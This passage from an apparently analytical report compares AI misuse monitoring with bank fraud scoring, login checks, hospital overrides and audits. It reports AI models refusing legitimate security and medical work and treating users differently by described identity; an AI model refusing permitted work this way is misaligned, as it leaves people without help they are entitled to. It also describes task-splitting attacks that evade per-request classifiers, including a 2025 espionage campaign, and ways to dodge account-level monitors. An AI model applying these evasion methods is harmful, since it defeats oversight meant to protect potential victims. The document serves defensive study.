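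A stricter filter on single requests would do little to stop task splitting. Three safety classifiers rated about 97% of the parts as harmless. If a classifier flags 3% of parts independently, it flags at least one part of a six-part task only 1 − 0.97⁶ = 17% of the time. To catch many more, it would have to flag requests that honest employees routinely make.

Splitting a task helps an attacker only if they can't do the whole task with a model that refuses less often. Kothamasu and colleagues tested this using a small model with its refusals removed, which attempted every task but completed none of them.

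In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) selected 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that well-guarded models refused. A weak model without safeguards did little better than guessing on its own. GPT-5, asked directly, got about 1% right, mostly because it refused. When the weak model split each question into innocent-looking ones, put those to GPT-5 and worked out an answer from the replies, it got 51% right. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from doing laboratory work, but the result shows that a model can supply knowledge it would refuse to give directly.

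### The espionage case of 2025

Attackers have also split tasks in practice. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

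The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. It kept track of the overall plan outside the model and combined the results. The operators also said they worked for real security companies and were testing defences, which nobody had verified. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The model sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

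Anthropic eventually detected the group because its activity was sustained. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. It later improved its classifiers and began working on earlier detection.

The case supports monitoring accounts over time, since checks on individual requests hadn't stopped the group. But detection came too late for some victims and depended on the group being in a hurry. A more patient group could have worked at the pace of an ordinary security team. Anthropic could also see only what happened on its own models, so it wouldn't have known if the group had given other parts of the work to a competitor's models.

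### Monitors that read a whole conversation or account

Brown and colleagues compared a monitor that judges single requests with one that judges users. They scored each by the chance that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. A standard safety classifier scored 0.60 on the divided questions, and 0.76 after the researchers trained it on examples of the same attack.

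The monitor for users kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, out of as many as 400, and had a language model judge them together. This raised the small trained classifier's score only from 0.76 to 0.79. A larger model improved from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because it was better at working out what the requests had in common.

Attackers were harder to detect when they also sent harmless requests. A simpler monitor that looked only at recent requests could miss older harmful ones once enough harmless ones had followed. The monitor that kept the most suspicious requests avoided this problem, but it still produced many more false positives when attackers mixed in harmless requests. If only a few of an attacker's requests look odd, a monitor strict enough to catch the attacker also flags honest users who make a few odd requests.

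Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on simulated conversations between users and AI agents. They allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. With the same underlying model, a monitor given only the agent's latest message detected 78% of the split tasks, while one given the whole conversation so far detected 96%.

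The 10% allowance is generous. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the better monitor may flag about 100 harmless conversations for each attack it detects. A provider couldn't reasonably block every flagged conversation, but it could recheck them with a slower, more accurate system.

The monitors also had trouble with timing. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent first agreed to something harmful and before it carried out the overall goal. In one conversation, the agent agreed at message 25 to send a fraudulent email and sent off the stolen data at message 68, so a warning at message 71 would have come too late to stop the theft.

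The monitor that detected 96% of the divided tasks flagged only 17% of them at the right time, and no monitor did better than 50%. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag might still prevent the attack, but the provider then has little evidence to justify interrupting the user, and an honest user may well take the same first steps.

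Many monitors also reacted to requests that the agent had already refused. Most of the models the researchers tried as monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The researchers count these as false positives because no harm followed, which makes sense when deciding whether to stop the conversation. But a refused attempt is still evidence about the user, which matters for an account's running total.

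A single AI model wrote the agents' side of all these conversations, and the main results don't cover attackers who try to fool the monitor. As with the bank detectors, the monitor could perform much worse against someone who has practised evading it.

### Several accounts and several providers

Anyone who limits a running total has to decide whose actions count toward it. A bank asked the European Banking Authority whether the limits on small payments apply to an account as a whole or separately to each person authorised to use it, and whether to count cards and transfers together. If each of five cards has its own €100 total, a thief who steals all five can spend €500 before the first check, compared with €100 if the cards share one total.

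In the example of ten requests, a user could send the first five from one account and the rest from another. The accounts would total 107 and 158, both below 200, so neither would trigger a check. Verifying identity makes extra accounts harder to get, but it suits restricted tools better than a free chatbot that people can try without registering.

Totals for whole organisations create the opposite problem, because 200 employees who share a limit of 200 can use it up in a morning with ordinary questions. If each employee has a separate limit, a dishonest employer can divide a task among them. A provider could keep both kinds of total, with a much higher limit for the organisation.

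Stricter identity checks don't help when the attacker uses a different company for each part of the task. People guessing card details spread their attempts across shops in the same way, but a card network could count the attempts across all the shops. AI companies have no equivalent network, and some models run on the attacker's own computer, where no provider sees the requests. Companies could share warnings about particular accounts or methods. Pooling everyone's conversations would catch more, but it would seriously invade people's privacy.

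### Data that the provider doesn't keep

A provider can't review a conversation it has deleted or promised not to store. It could score each request while answering it and keep only the number. This would protect the customer's secrets and still allow a running total. But the total would miss tasks whose parts all score close to zero, and nobody could later check whether a score had been fair. Brown and colleagues' monitor needs the text of up to 30 requests, which a law firm or hospital may not be able to let a provider keep.

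The period a total covers also matters. A 30-day total misses a task spread over two months, but if the total never expires, every regular user eventually crosses the threshold. European payment rules avoid this by restarting the count after each successful check. An AI provider could do the same if it had a check that was quick enough and revealed something about the task.

### People whose work is risky every day

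Running totals are hardest on people whose jobs require risky requests. Suppose a security tester sends 20 requests a day, each with a risk of 30. The seventh request brings the total to 210, which exceeds the limit of 200 and triggers the check on the first day. Over 20 working days, the total would be 12,000, or 60 times the limit.

The provider could compare each user with their own past instead. The tester would then look normal at 600 a day, while a schoolteacher who suddenly reached 600 would not. But that leaves room for a bust-out, because a patient attacker can increase their use gradually until a high total looks normal. An AI provider that raised limits automatically after months of good behaviour would make the same mistake as the lender, because an account with a clean record may belong to an honest person or to an attacker who hasn't yet made a harmful request.

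It is safer to base a higher limit on verified attributes and use good behaviour mainly to decide how often to check. The tester's limit might rise to 15,000 once the provider confirms their employer. The provider could also cap daily use at, say, 1,000. An account that was stolen, or given a good record in order to misuse it later, could then do only a fifteenth of the damage before the next day's review, and an honest tester would rarely notice the daily cap.

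A dishonest tester could still spread a harmful project over several weeks within these limits. To prevent this, the provider could tie the total to a particular job. The tester would name the systems and dates in advance, the client would confirm them, and requests outside that scope would count against a much smaller limit. This takes more effort than most users would accept, so it is practical only for the most dangerous work.

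## False alarms, exceptions and appeals

A misuse classifier can correctly pass 99% of honest requests and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 100 of a million requests to an AI provider are malicious, and the classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,000 alarms, and only 95 of them, fewer than one in 100, are correct.

Now suppose verified users send another million requests, of which only ten are malicious. The classifier still raises about 10,000 alarms, but only nine or ten are right. Bayes' theorem explains the difference:

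odds that an alarm is right = odds that a request is malicious × (share of malicious requests flagged / share of honest requests flagged)

The last factor is 95% / 1% = 95 for both groups. Malicious requests are a tenth as common among verified users, so an alarm about a verified user is about a tenth as likely to be right.

The provider could use a looser threshold for them. In this example, the looser threshold catches 80% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones:

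| Users and threshold | Malicious requests per million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, strict | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 5 |
| Everyone, looser | 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Verified, strict | 10 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Verified, looser | 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 2 |

Loosening the threshold avoids about 9,000 false alarms in each group. It lets through 15 more malicious requests from the public but only 1.5 more from verified users. If the provider considers a missed malicious request 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it should loosen the threshold for verified users and keep the strict one for the public.

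This only works if the provider admits the right people. If attackers get into the verified group and send 90 more malicious requests, the group becomes as risky as the public, and the looser threshold misses 20 malicious requests instead of two. A single stolen account could send 90 requests in an afternoon. Attackers also have a reason to try to get in, because the verified group has the loosest threshold.

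### Lockouts and declined payments

Login checks mostly delay honest people, but they can also lock some out. At Google, 2.7% of users who faced a check still hadn't got in a week later. The share was higher among users who needed only a password, so the checks weren't the main reason people lost access.

In the Telenor data, people who rarely logged in faced far more checks per login, even though they had done nothing suspicious.

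Wrongly declined payments are harder to count, because a bank that stops a payment may never learn whether it was honest. Card fraud is so rare in Europe that a score flagging only 1% of honest payments could still stop more than 70 of them for each fraud. The financial company that tested a detector for disguised browsers has a real figure, but for suspicious sessions rather than payments. Blocking every session the detector flagged would have turned away about 49 apparently honest customers for each suspected thief.

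Stronger protection for trusted accounts can also lock out their owners. OpenAI lets users who have lost their security keys recover their accounts with a saved recovery key after a 48-hour wait.

### Security researchers' complaints

In April 2026, security researchers complained that Claude Code was blocking work it had accepted days earlier. PiunikaWeb reported that one suspicious passage in a conversation could make the program reject a harmless follow-up, so people had to restart the session. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), Helton, who tests companies' defences, describes a block after a question about git hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code.

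Helton applied to Anthropic's verification programme and was approved a few days later. The approval didn't cover ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The safeguards had earlier blocked a harmless question from Helton, but they didn't block a request for ransomware, and the model wrote some.

The complaints grew when Anthropic released Fable in June. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said the model rejected even "reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code triggered a switch to a weaker model. A programmer who didn't mention security could therefore get better help than one who was trying to be careful.

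Suiche nevertheless thought it was right to start with strict safeguards and relax them later. That makes sense for a new model whose dangers nobody knows well, as long as the provider does relax the safeguards.

The US government also pushed Anthropic towards stricter safeguards. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), the government forced the company to suspend Fable in June and allowed it back two weeks later. Anthropic said that a new safeguard would make the model reject some "benign requests". OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the government acted partly because of a claim that people could bypass the existing safeguards. Concern about attacks that the safeguards might miss therefore led to more false alarms for honest users.

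False alarms do the most harm during an attack. Forkast describes investigators of a breach who found that commercial models couldn't distinguish the intruders' activity from the repair work. They switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines. Tim Becker, one of the researchers who complained in April, argued that serious attackers use such models anyway, so the blocks mainly affect defenders. But the state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in 2025 shows that some capable attackers rely on commercial models.

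Campbell and colleagues found that the three models at the student defence competition, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the defenders' requests. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack, 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, and no requests to analyse logs. The students most needed help with the tasks that the models refused most often.

The competition data suggest that refusals depended more on a request's overall meaning than on particular words, at least for the older models. Suiche, by contrast, suspected that Fable's safeguards simply looked for words associated with security. In the competition, the models refused requests with words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as others. But a program that predicted refusals from such words and statements of permission scored only 0.57, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, while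 one that used the request's overall meaning scored 0.83. Banning fewer words therefore wouldn't be enough, because defenders and attackers often discuss the same things.

Biologists have similar difficulties. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks for harmless human proteins, proteins from dangerous germs, and proteins from the most tightly controlled germs and toxins. The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the requests.

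A high refusal rate didn't mean that a model was good at recognising danger. The study measured this with Youden's J, which is the share of risky cases flagged minus the share of harmless cases flagged. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests, so its extra refusals bothered researchers without improving safety on this test.

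The companies' main answer is verification. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* says that everyone can use the company's general models to review code and fix known flaws, but classifiers may interrupt analysis of malicious software. It advises professionals whose work is blocked to apply for verification. OpenAI warns approved users that they may still get a safety message if a request looks high-risk or is too ambiguous. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* suggests that security teams track how often models refuse them and plan accordingly. A team would then at least know before an emergency which tasks it can't rely on a model for.

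### The same request from different people

Some false alarms depend on how users describe themselves. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, put short biographies before requests to GPT-3.5. The model refused requests for conservative political arguments 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal ones. For liberal arguments, the rates were 68% for conservatives and 40% for liberals. The model also tended to treat fans of American football teams with conservative supporters more like conservatives.

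These percentages overstate how often ordinary users would notice a difference, because the researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some biographies but not others. When users asked for dangerous or illegal information, the model refused women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. This is weaker evidence of bias, because two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group could also produce significantly different refusal rates, so the details of the biographies may explain part of the effect.

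*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that Claude withheld information more often from users whose biographies described them as less educated. All the models in the study gave worse answers to people with less education or weaker English. Newer models also react to irrelevant details.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about politics, religion, race and gender. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black. When the instruction imitated African American English instead, refusals almost disappeared. Neither the claim nor the dialect changed how dangerous the task was. The researchers wrote the dialect themselves and used it only in the instruction, so real speakers may get different results.

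Treating users differently is easier to defend when the difference reflects their training. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) compared 22 pairs of medical cases, with one case in each pair written as a patient's question and the other as a doctor's. In one pair, a person dependent on a sedative was running out of pills and couldn't see a specialist for weeks. Claude Opus refused in all five attempts to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule all five times.

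Across five models, patients were less likely to get the advice that doctors got. The gap was 13.1 percentage points for actions where the models' caution conflicted with medical need, with no clear gap for other actions. The patient and doctor versions also differed in wording and in at least one medical detail, so the stated profession may not account for the whole gap.

A doctor can supervise the treatment, so some difference between the answers given to doctors and patients is reasonable. But the models had no proof that the user was a doctor, so honest patients went without advice that they could have got by posing as one. Where the information is already public, as it often is in medicine, withholding it from honest patients protects few people.

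Other tests found no such advantage for experts. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that claiming to be a physician or researcher didn't measurably reduce the warnings in five models' answers, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect. Answers averaged 259 to 268 words when the user stated any identity, including that of a patient, and 188 words when the user stated none. Kucherenko and colleagues found that two of the small models they tested refused more often after a polite introduction from a court or lawyer than after an explicit attempt to override the models' safety training.

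More context can also make refusals more accurate. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) edited requests for help with research misconduct and sent the original and edited versions to eight models. Stating the requester's motive raised refusals from 55% to 63%, and spelling out which facts the user wanted to hide raised them from 49% to 65%. Replacing a stated aim of misleading people with the innocent one of improving the document lowered refusals only from 44% to 41%, which could be chance.

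A provider can check its own models by sending identical requests with different user biographies and comparing the refusals. A verified qualification may justify a difference, but the provider should treat differences due to ethnicity or a favourite football team as errors, even if its overall refusal rate looks good.

### Emergency overrides in hospitals

A hospital can't refuse access whenever it is unsure, because a doctor who can't see a patient's allergies may give the wrong drug. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* argues that care is too unpredictable for strict rules, so staff must be able to bypass them in an emergency. Many hospitals therefore let staff open a restricted record if they give a reason. The system logs the access, and somebody can review it later.

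*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis, describes two such overrides. The ordinary override is for legitimate work not foreseen in the access rules, such as answering a former patient's question, and staff usually pick a reason from a list. The emergency override is for urgent cases. Staff have to write a reason, and under national guidance hospitals are to follow up every use as a deviation from normal procedure.

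The logs show how differently staff used them:

| Hospitals | Period | Ordinary overrides | Emergency overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in central Norway | One month | 54,096 | 67 |
| Sørlandet Hospital | Two months | 33,397 | 180 |

Staff used the ordinary override for 17% of record openings at the eight hospitals, and for about 15% of opened documents at Rikshospitalet in Oslo. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a higher figure from Norway, where 12,298 employees, about 45% of users, had authorised themselves to open roughly half of 100,000 patient records.

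Røstad and Edsberg (2006) concluded from one hospital's logs that staff used overrides too often for them to count as exceptions. The logs were too large, and the reasons staff gave too uninformative, to search effectively for misuse. At two minutes each, reviewing one month's 54,096 ordinary overrides would take about 1,800 hours, a month's work for 11 full-time employees. Reviewing the 67 emergency overrides would take a little over two hours.

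The reasons that staff gave weren't always true, either. At Rikshospitalet, a third of the most frequent override users didn't consciously choose a reason from the list. At Sørlandet, the list lacked some common reasons and had no option for "other", so staff sometimes had to choose a false one. A reviewer then couldn't tell whether a false reason meant that the employee was dishonest or that the list was incomplete.

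Logging can deter snooping, but it can also discourage legitimate work. Hystad cites a survey in which 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would record it. Even with logging, between 13.6% and 17.6% of users in that survey and a later one admitted to reading confidential information without a professional reason.

Røstad and Edsberg put the informative reasons to better use by finding where the normal rules were wrong. If nurses override the system every day to answer patients' calls, the hospital should give them that access and save the override for unexpected needs. This reduces exceptions without keeping anyone from their work, and leaves reviewers time to examine the rest.

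An AI provider could offer verified defenders an emergency override on the same terms. But in the example at the start of this section, the strict threshold produces 10,000 false alarms per million requests from verified users. If those users overrode every false alarm, reviewers would have to read 10,000 explanations. The provider would therefore have to correct the classifier's most common mistakes before offering the override.

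### How to apply and how to appeal

At present, a security worker whose request is blocked can apply for verified access. The two companies' rules for this differ:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What an individual needs | A paid plan, a photo ID and a description of the work | A paid plan, stronger account security, a physical security key and an identity check |
| Stated waiting time | Two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, with no target for Specialized Access | None |
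| Who can't qualify | Users of the free plan, and individuals who want the two higher tiers | People under 18 or in unsupported regions, and individuals who want Daybreak Red |
| After a rejection | A new application after seven days | Another attempt, if the verification process offers one |

Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. This helps a tester who can do part of the job with Defense Access, but it is less helpful to one who mainly writes attack tools. OpenAI says only that the identity check may be quick and that the rest depends on its review, so applicants can't plan around a date.

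OpenAI's security requirements can also exclude people who could easily prove their identity. Company-managed accounts can't use the stronger account security, for example, so their users have to rely on their employer to apply. Two security keys, the TrustKey T110 and T120, don't qualify either.

Verification programmes mostly offer a higher level of access rather than an appeal against a particular decision. A researcher who can't get a summary of a blog post has to prove who they are, even though the issue is whether the blog post is dangerous. A student or hobby programmer may have no professional work to describe, so a quick way to report a mistaken refusal would be more useful to them than a verification programme.

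OpenAI asks users to contact support if a clearly defensive request is blocked, and to include the exact error message, the request ID and a short description of the task. It warns them not to include secrets or details of systems they plan to test. Anthropic tells approved users who still get blocked to check that an administrator has switched on their access and that the work falls within their tier. These checks solve a common problem but don't help if the classifier made a mistake.

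Appealing a failed identity check is harder. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the result or give details of the checks behind it. When OpenAI discovered that a technical error on its side had affected verification for Daybreak Blue, it apologised and asked users who had lost access to apply again under the current rules. It didn't guarantee approval. Honest users had to do extra work because of the company's mistake. OpenAI had good reason to recheck the accounts, but it could have reviewed these users' new applications first.

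### How much should a refusal explain?

An explanation helps an honest user correct a misunderstanding, but it can also help an attacker get around the safeguard. How much it helps each of them depends on the detail:

| What the provider reveals | Use to an honest user | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard stopped the request | Shows that the software isn't broken | Little, since the missing answer already suggests it |
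| The general subject, such as biology | Shows which verification programme might help | Some |
| Whether the model or a classifier refused | Helps a customer check their settings | Some, because the two have different weaknesses |
| The exact words or score that caused it | Makes the request easy to fix | A lot, because each attempt shows what to change |

The first two rows should be available to everyone. An attacker who can send thousands of requests will learn roughly where the boundary lies anyway, whereas an honest user may give up after one unexplained refusal. Fable's notice in June fell slightly short because it said the safeguards had flagged a message for "cybersecurity or biology topics". A biologist who had accidentally used a word from computer security couldn't tell which subject had triggered the flag.

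Helton's error message was more useful. It named the restriction on cyber content, linked to the application form and suggested an older model, but did not show which part of the question about git hooks had triggered the block.

Exact details would help attackers too much to include in an automatic message, but a person reviewing an appeal could give some of them to a verified user. The provider knows who is asking, and a slow review makes it impractical to test thousands of variations. Anthropic's seven-day wait between applications similarly limits each applicant to at most about 52 attempts a year, which is too few for the sort of automated search that works against classifiers.

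That limit would also let a provider explain a failed application more fully. The provider could say that a document had expired or a client reference was missing, without describing how it detects forgeries. Honest applicants could then send the right document, though a forged one would still have to pass the checks.

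## How risk-scoring systems are audited

An appeal can correct one refusal, but it takes an audit to find out whether a system keeps making the same mistake. What auditors can learn depends mainly on their access. A researcher with an ordinary account sees only how the service responds. A bank's own reviewers can inspect the model, and a government auditor can ask an agency for its files.

### Testing login systems from outside

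Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2019), in *Is This Really You?*, tried to infer the login rules of eight large online services. They invented 28 people, each with a job, a typing speed, a computer and an internet address in Cologne. Between December 2017 and March 2018, software logged in as these people, scrolled through their feeds and read the local news. Each person completed 20 sessions of up to two hours to give the accounts a normal history before the tests began. The researchers had 204 usable accounts. They needed so many because every test login becomes part of an account's history and may change the next result.

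The researchers first changed only the IP address, using another connection in the same building, connections in Frankfurt, Paris and Oregon, and the anonymity network Tor. They then tried all 31 combinations of changes to five signals: address, browser, language, time and screen size. If a service had reacted to the address alone, they used an address just short of triggering that reaction, so that a small additional change could trigger it.

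| Service | When it asked for more proof | Signals that seemed to count |
|---|---|---|
| GOG.com | At any new address, even in the same building | Address |
| Amazon | At an address in another country | Address |
| LinkedIn | At an address in another country, or in another German city if any other signal changed | All five |
| Google | At an address in another country, or in another German city with a new browser at an unusual time | Address, browser, time and screen size |
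| Facebook | On two very active accounts, when at least the address, browser and screen size changed | Unclear |
| Steam, Twitch and iCloud | Never | Unknown |

The last row shows the main limit of such tests. These three services may have had no risk-based check, used signals that the researchers didn't vary, or quietly alerted their staff, and an outside tester can't tell which. The researchers also made only one or two test logins per account, so some results could be flukes.

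The audit led to one definite improvement. When Facebook offered to text a code to the user, it displayed the full phone number. A thief could have called the owner and talked them into reading out the code. The researchers reported this on 4 September 2018, and Facebook fixed it two days later.

*Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (Makowski and Pöhn, 2023) repeated the exercise at Google, Amazon and Facebook in late 2022, with 14 accounts and 22 tests. On an unfamiliar public Wi-Fi network, Google asked for more proof of identity only if creating the account had required a phone number. Adding a number later made no difference. The first study couldn't have found this because it didn't compare ways of creating an account.

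Some of the checks were weak. Amazon asked users to retype the password and solve a puzzle, which does little to stop a thief who has the password. When one Google account had no recovery information, Google let the user in after they supplied a new phone number and entered the code sent to it, which proves only that the user has a phone. Facebook either let people in or blocked them, and it told those it blocked that their login details were wrong.

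Wiefling and colleagues had suspected that Facebook protected only important accounts. Makowski and Pöhn found no sign of this, but their oldest Facebook account was only a month old, so the question remains open. They also ran many tests on the same accounts, so when Google required password resets on two of them, the researchers couldn't tell whether the latest login or the rapid series of logins had caused the resets.

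Researchers already test AI models in much the same way when they compare refusals across user descriptions. A model may answer a request once and refuse it the next time, so an auditor needs about 200 attempts at each version of a request to reliably tell a 10% refusal rate from a 20% one. Testing every combination of five signals takes 32 versions, including the unchanged one, or 6,400 requests. The provider may well ban the auditor, because thousands of slightly different risky requests look like probing.

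The higher access tiers are even harder to test. An honest auditor can't make up a security firm to get a verified account, so they need help from the provider or an approved customer.

### Limiting the fraud rate

European payment law takes a different approach to the exemption for low-risk payments. Banks and payment companies design their own risk scores, but they may use the exemption only while their measured fraud stays low. Solidgate, a payment company, lists the limits for cards, and the annex to the regulation sets lower ones for bank transfers:

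| Largest payment that may skip the second factor | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) defines the rate as follows:

fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments / value of all remote payments of the same type

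The fraud rate covers the past 90 days and includes fraud even if the bank recovers the money. Suppose a company handles €1 billion in online card payments in that time, of which €700,000 is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.07%, so it may use the exemption for payments of up to €100 but not €250.

Besides having a low rate, the company must score each payment in real time and find no warning signs, such as malicious software, unusual spending or an abnormal location.

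A company that exceeds a limit has to tell its regulator immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it must stop using the exemption for payments in that range. It can start again after one quarter at or below the limit, once it has notified the regulator and provided evidence.

Suppose a company exempts card payments of up to €250, and its fraud rates in four successive quarters are 0.05%, 0.07%, 0.08% and 0.05%. It reports to the regulator after the second quarter. After the third, it has to check all payments between €100 and €250 but can go on exempting smaller ones, because 0.08% is below the 0.13% limit for those payments. After the fourth, it can apply to exempt payments of up to €250 again.

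Every year, an auditor must examine how the company calculates its rate, along with its risk model and reported figures, so the company can't simply choose a flattering method. The auditor may work for the company if they are operationally independent, but an external auditor must do the audit in the first year and at least every three years after that. The European Commission justified regular audits by pointing out that fraud methods constantly change. Regulators can demand the full report, but the rules don't require the company to publish it, so the public knows the limits but not how close a particular company is to them.

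A company's overall fraud rate can be within the limit even when the rate among exempted payments is far above it. Suppose 90% of a company's payments by value require a second factor and have a fraud rate of 0.03%, while the other 10% are exempt and have a rate of 0.3%. The combined rate is 0.057%, just below the 0.06% limit for payments of up to €250, but the rate among exempted payments is five times that limit. Companies must record the two rates separately at least every quarter, so a regulator can find the problem by asking for the breakdown.

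According to the European Banking Authority, a company that wants to use the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate itself, whatever the rates of the others involved in the payment. This is practical, since a customer's bank can't be expected to know how much fraud the shop's bank has.

These limits still applied in early December 2026. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the new payment regulation on 1 December, and a final vote is scheduled for 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The article reports that the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so the current limits should apply to banks until at least mid-2028.

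The new law may also improve the fraud figures. If a criminal poses as a customer's bank and talks the customer into a payment, the bank will normally have to refund it, but only if the victim tells both the bank and the police. That gives people a reason to report thefts they might otherwise have been too embarrassed to mention. The refund rule doesn't cover criminals who pose as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser, so victims of those frauds will have less reason to report them.

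### Reviewing the model inside a bank

A fraud rate shows that something has gone wrong, but someone has to examine the model to find out why. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise US banks, issued guidance on model risk. Model risk is the harm that can result when a bank relies on a faulty model or uses a good one for the wrong purpose.

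The regulators wanted banks to have models validated by people who hadn't built them and had no stake in their approval. These reviewers also needed the expertise to find mistakes and enough influence to make managers fix them.

Validation had three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the design, the data and the assumptions. For a login score, they might question the assumption that attackers choose a browser without regard to the victim.
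- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank keeps checking that the model works as intended when customers, products or markets change.
- **Outcomes analysis.** Reviewers compare predictions with what actually happened. If a model gave 10,000 payments a 1% chance of being fraudulent, about 100 of them should turn out to be frauds.

Monitoring included overrides, in which an employee ignores or reverses the model's result. The regulators told banks to record the reasons for overrides and track the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 1,000 payments and analysts release 400 of them. If only two of the 400 prove fraudulent, the analysts are correcting a fault in the model, and the bank should fix the model. If 80 prove fraudulent, the analysts are releasing too many fraudulent payments. The hospital logs in Norway could support only part of this analysis, because the reasons staff gave were often uninformative.

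The guidance also made banks responsible for testing whether models they buy work for their own customers, even if the seller keeps the details secret. A company whose security team uses a commercial AI model is in a similar position. It can't inspect the classifier, but it can record which of its legitimate requests fail.

An AI provider could adopt most of this without waiting for a law. Its reviewers would need to see the classifiers, the thresholds, a sample of decisions and a record of every reversal, such as a suspension that support staff lifted or a false alarm that an analyst corrected. Outcomes analysis would be the difficult part, because the provider rarely learns what a user did with an answer.

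Such reviews do little for public trust by themselves. The bank pays the reviewers, and US supervisors keep most of what they learn about individual banks confidential. A customer whose payments keep failing cannot find out whether a reviewer has already identified the cause.

### Public audits of government scores

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and publishes much of its work. It examined CAPPS II, the planned successor to the airport system that Chakrabarti and Strauss criticised. CAPPS II would have checked each passenger's personal details against commercial and government databases and assigned the passenger a risk score.

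Congress barred the government from deploying CAPPS II, except for tests, until GAO had reported on eight issues. They included the accuracy of the data, safeguards against abuse and a way for passengers to contest mistakes. In February 2004, GAO reported that the agency in charge had fully dealt with only one of the eight, the creation of an oversight board. The government abandoned the system later that year. GAO then reviewed the replacement, Secure Flight, and in 2009 found that it generally met nine of the ten conditions Congress had set by then.

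This audit had unusual force because funding depended on it. When GAO examined another passenger score in 2013, it could only make a recommendation. Airport officers gave passengers points for behaviour that supposedly revealed stress, fear or deception, and passengers with enough points got additional screening. The programme had cost about $900 million since 2007. GAO reviewed the research and found that people detect deception no better than chance, or only slightly better. Officers at some airports also referred passengers far more often than officers at others. GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding, and the Department of Homeland Security disagreed.

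In the department's own study, the points identified high-risk passengers better than random selection did. But there were hardly any terrorists to count, so the study counted substitutes, such as arrests and forged documents. GAO criticised its methods. Even a perfect study of this kind could not have shown that the points identify terrorists, because a method that finds people with forged documents may be useless for finding bombers.

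Auditors and journalists examined a model that Rotterdam used to score people on benefits for their risk of welfare fraud. The model was trained on past investigations, and the city used its rankings to decide whom to investigate. Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year.

In 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of the model itself, which they had obtained with its training data after freedom-of-information requests. This access let them change one characteristic of an imaginary person and see exactly how the score changed. They could repeat the test as often as they liked, with no risk of having an account suspended. The model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke little Dutch.

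Unlike the researchers who tested login systems, the journalists didn't have to guess at hidden rules, but they could not easily establish who had committed fraud. The city's labels came from earlier investigations, so people who had never been investigated had no label. If investigators had looked harder at one group, they would have found more errors there, and a model trained on the results could then send them back to the same group.

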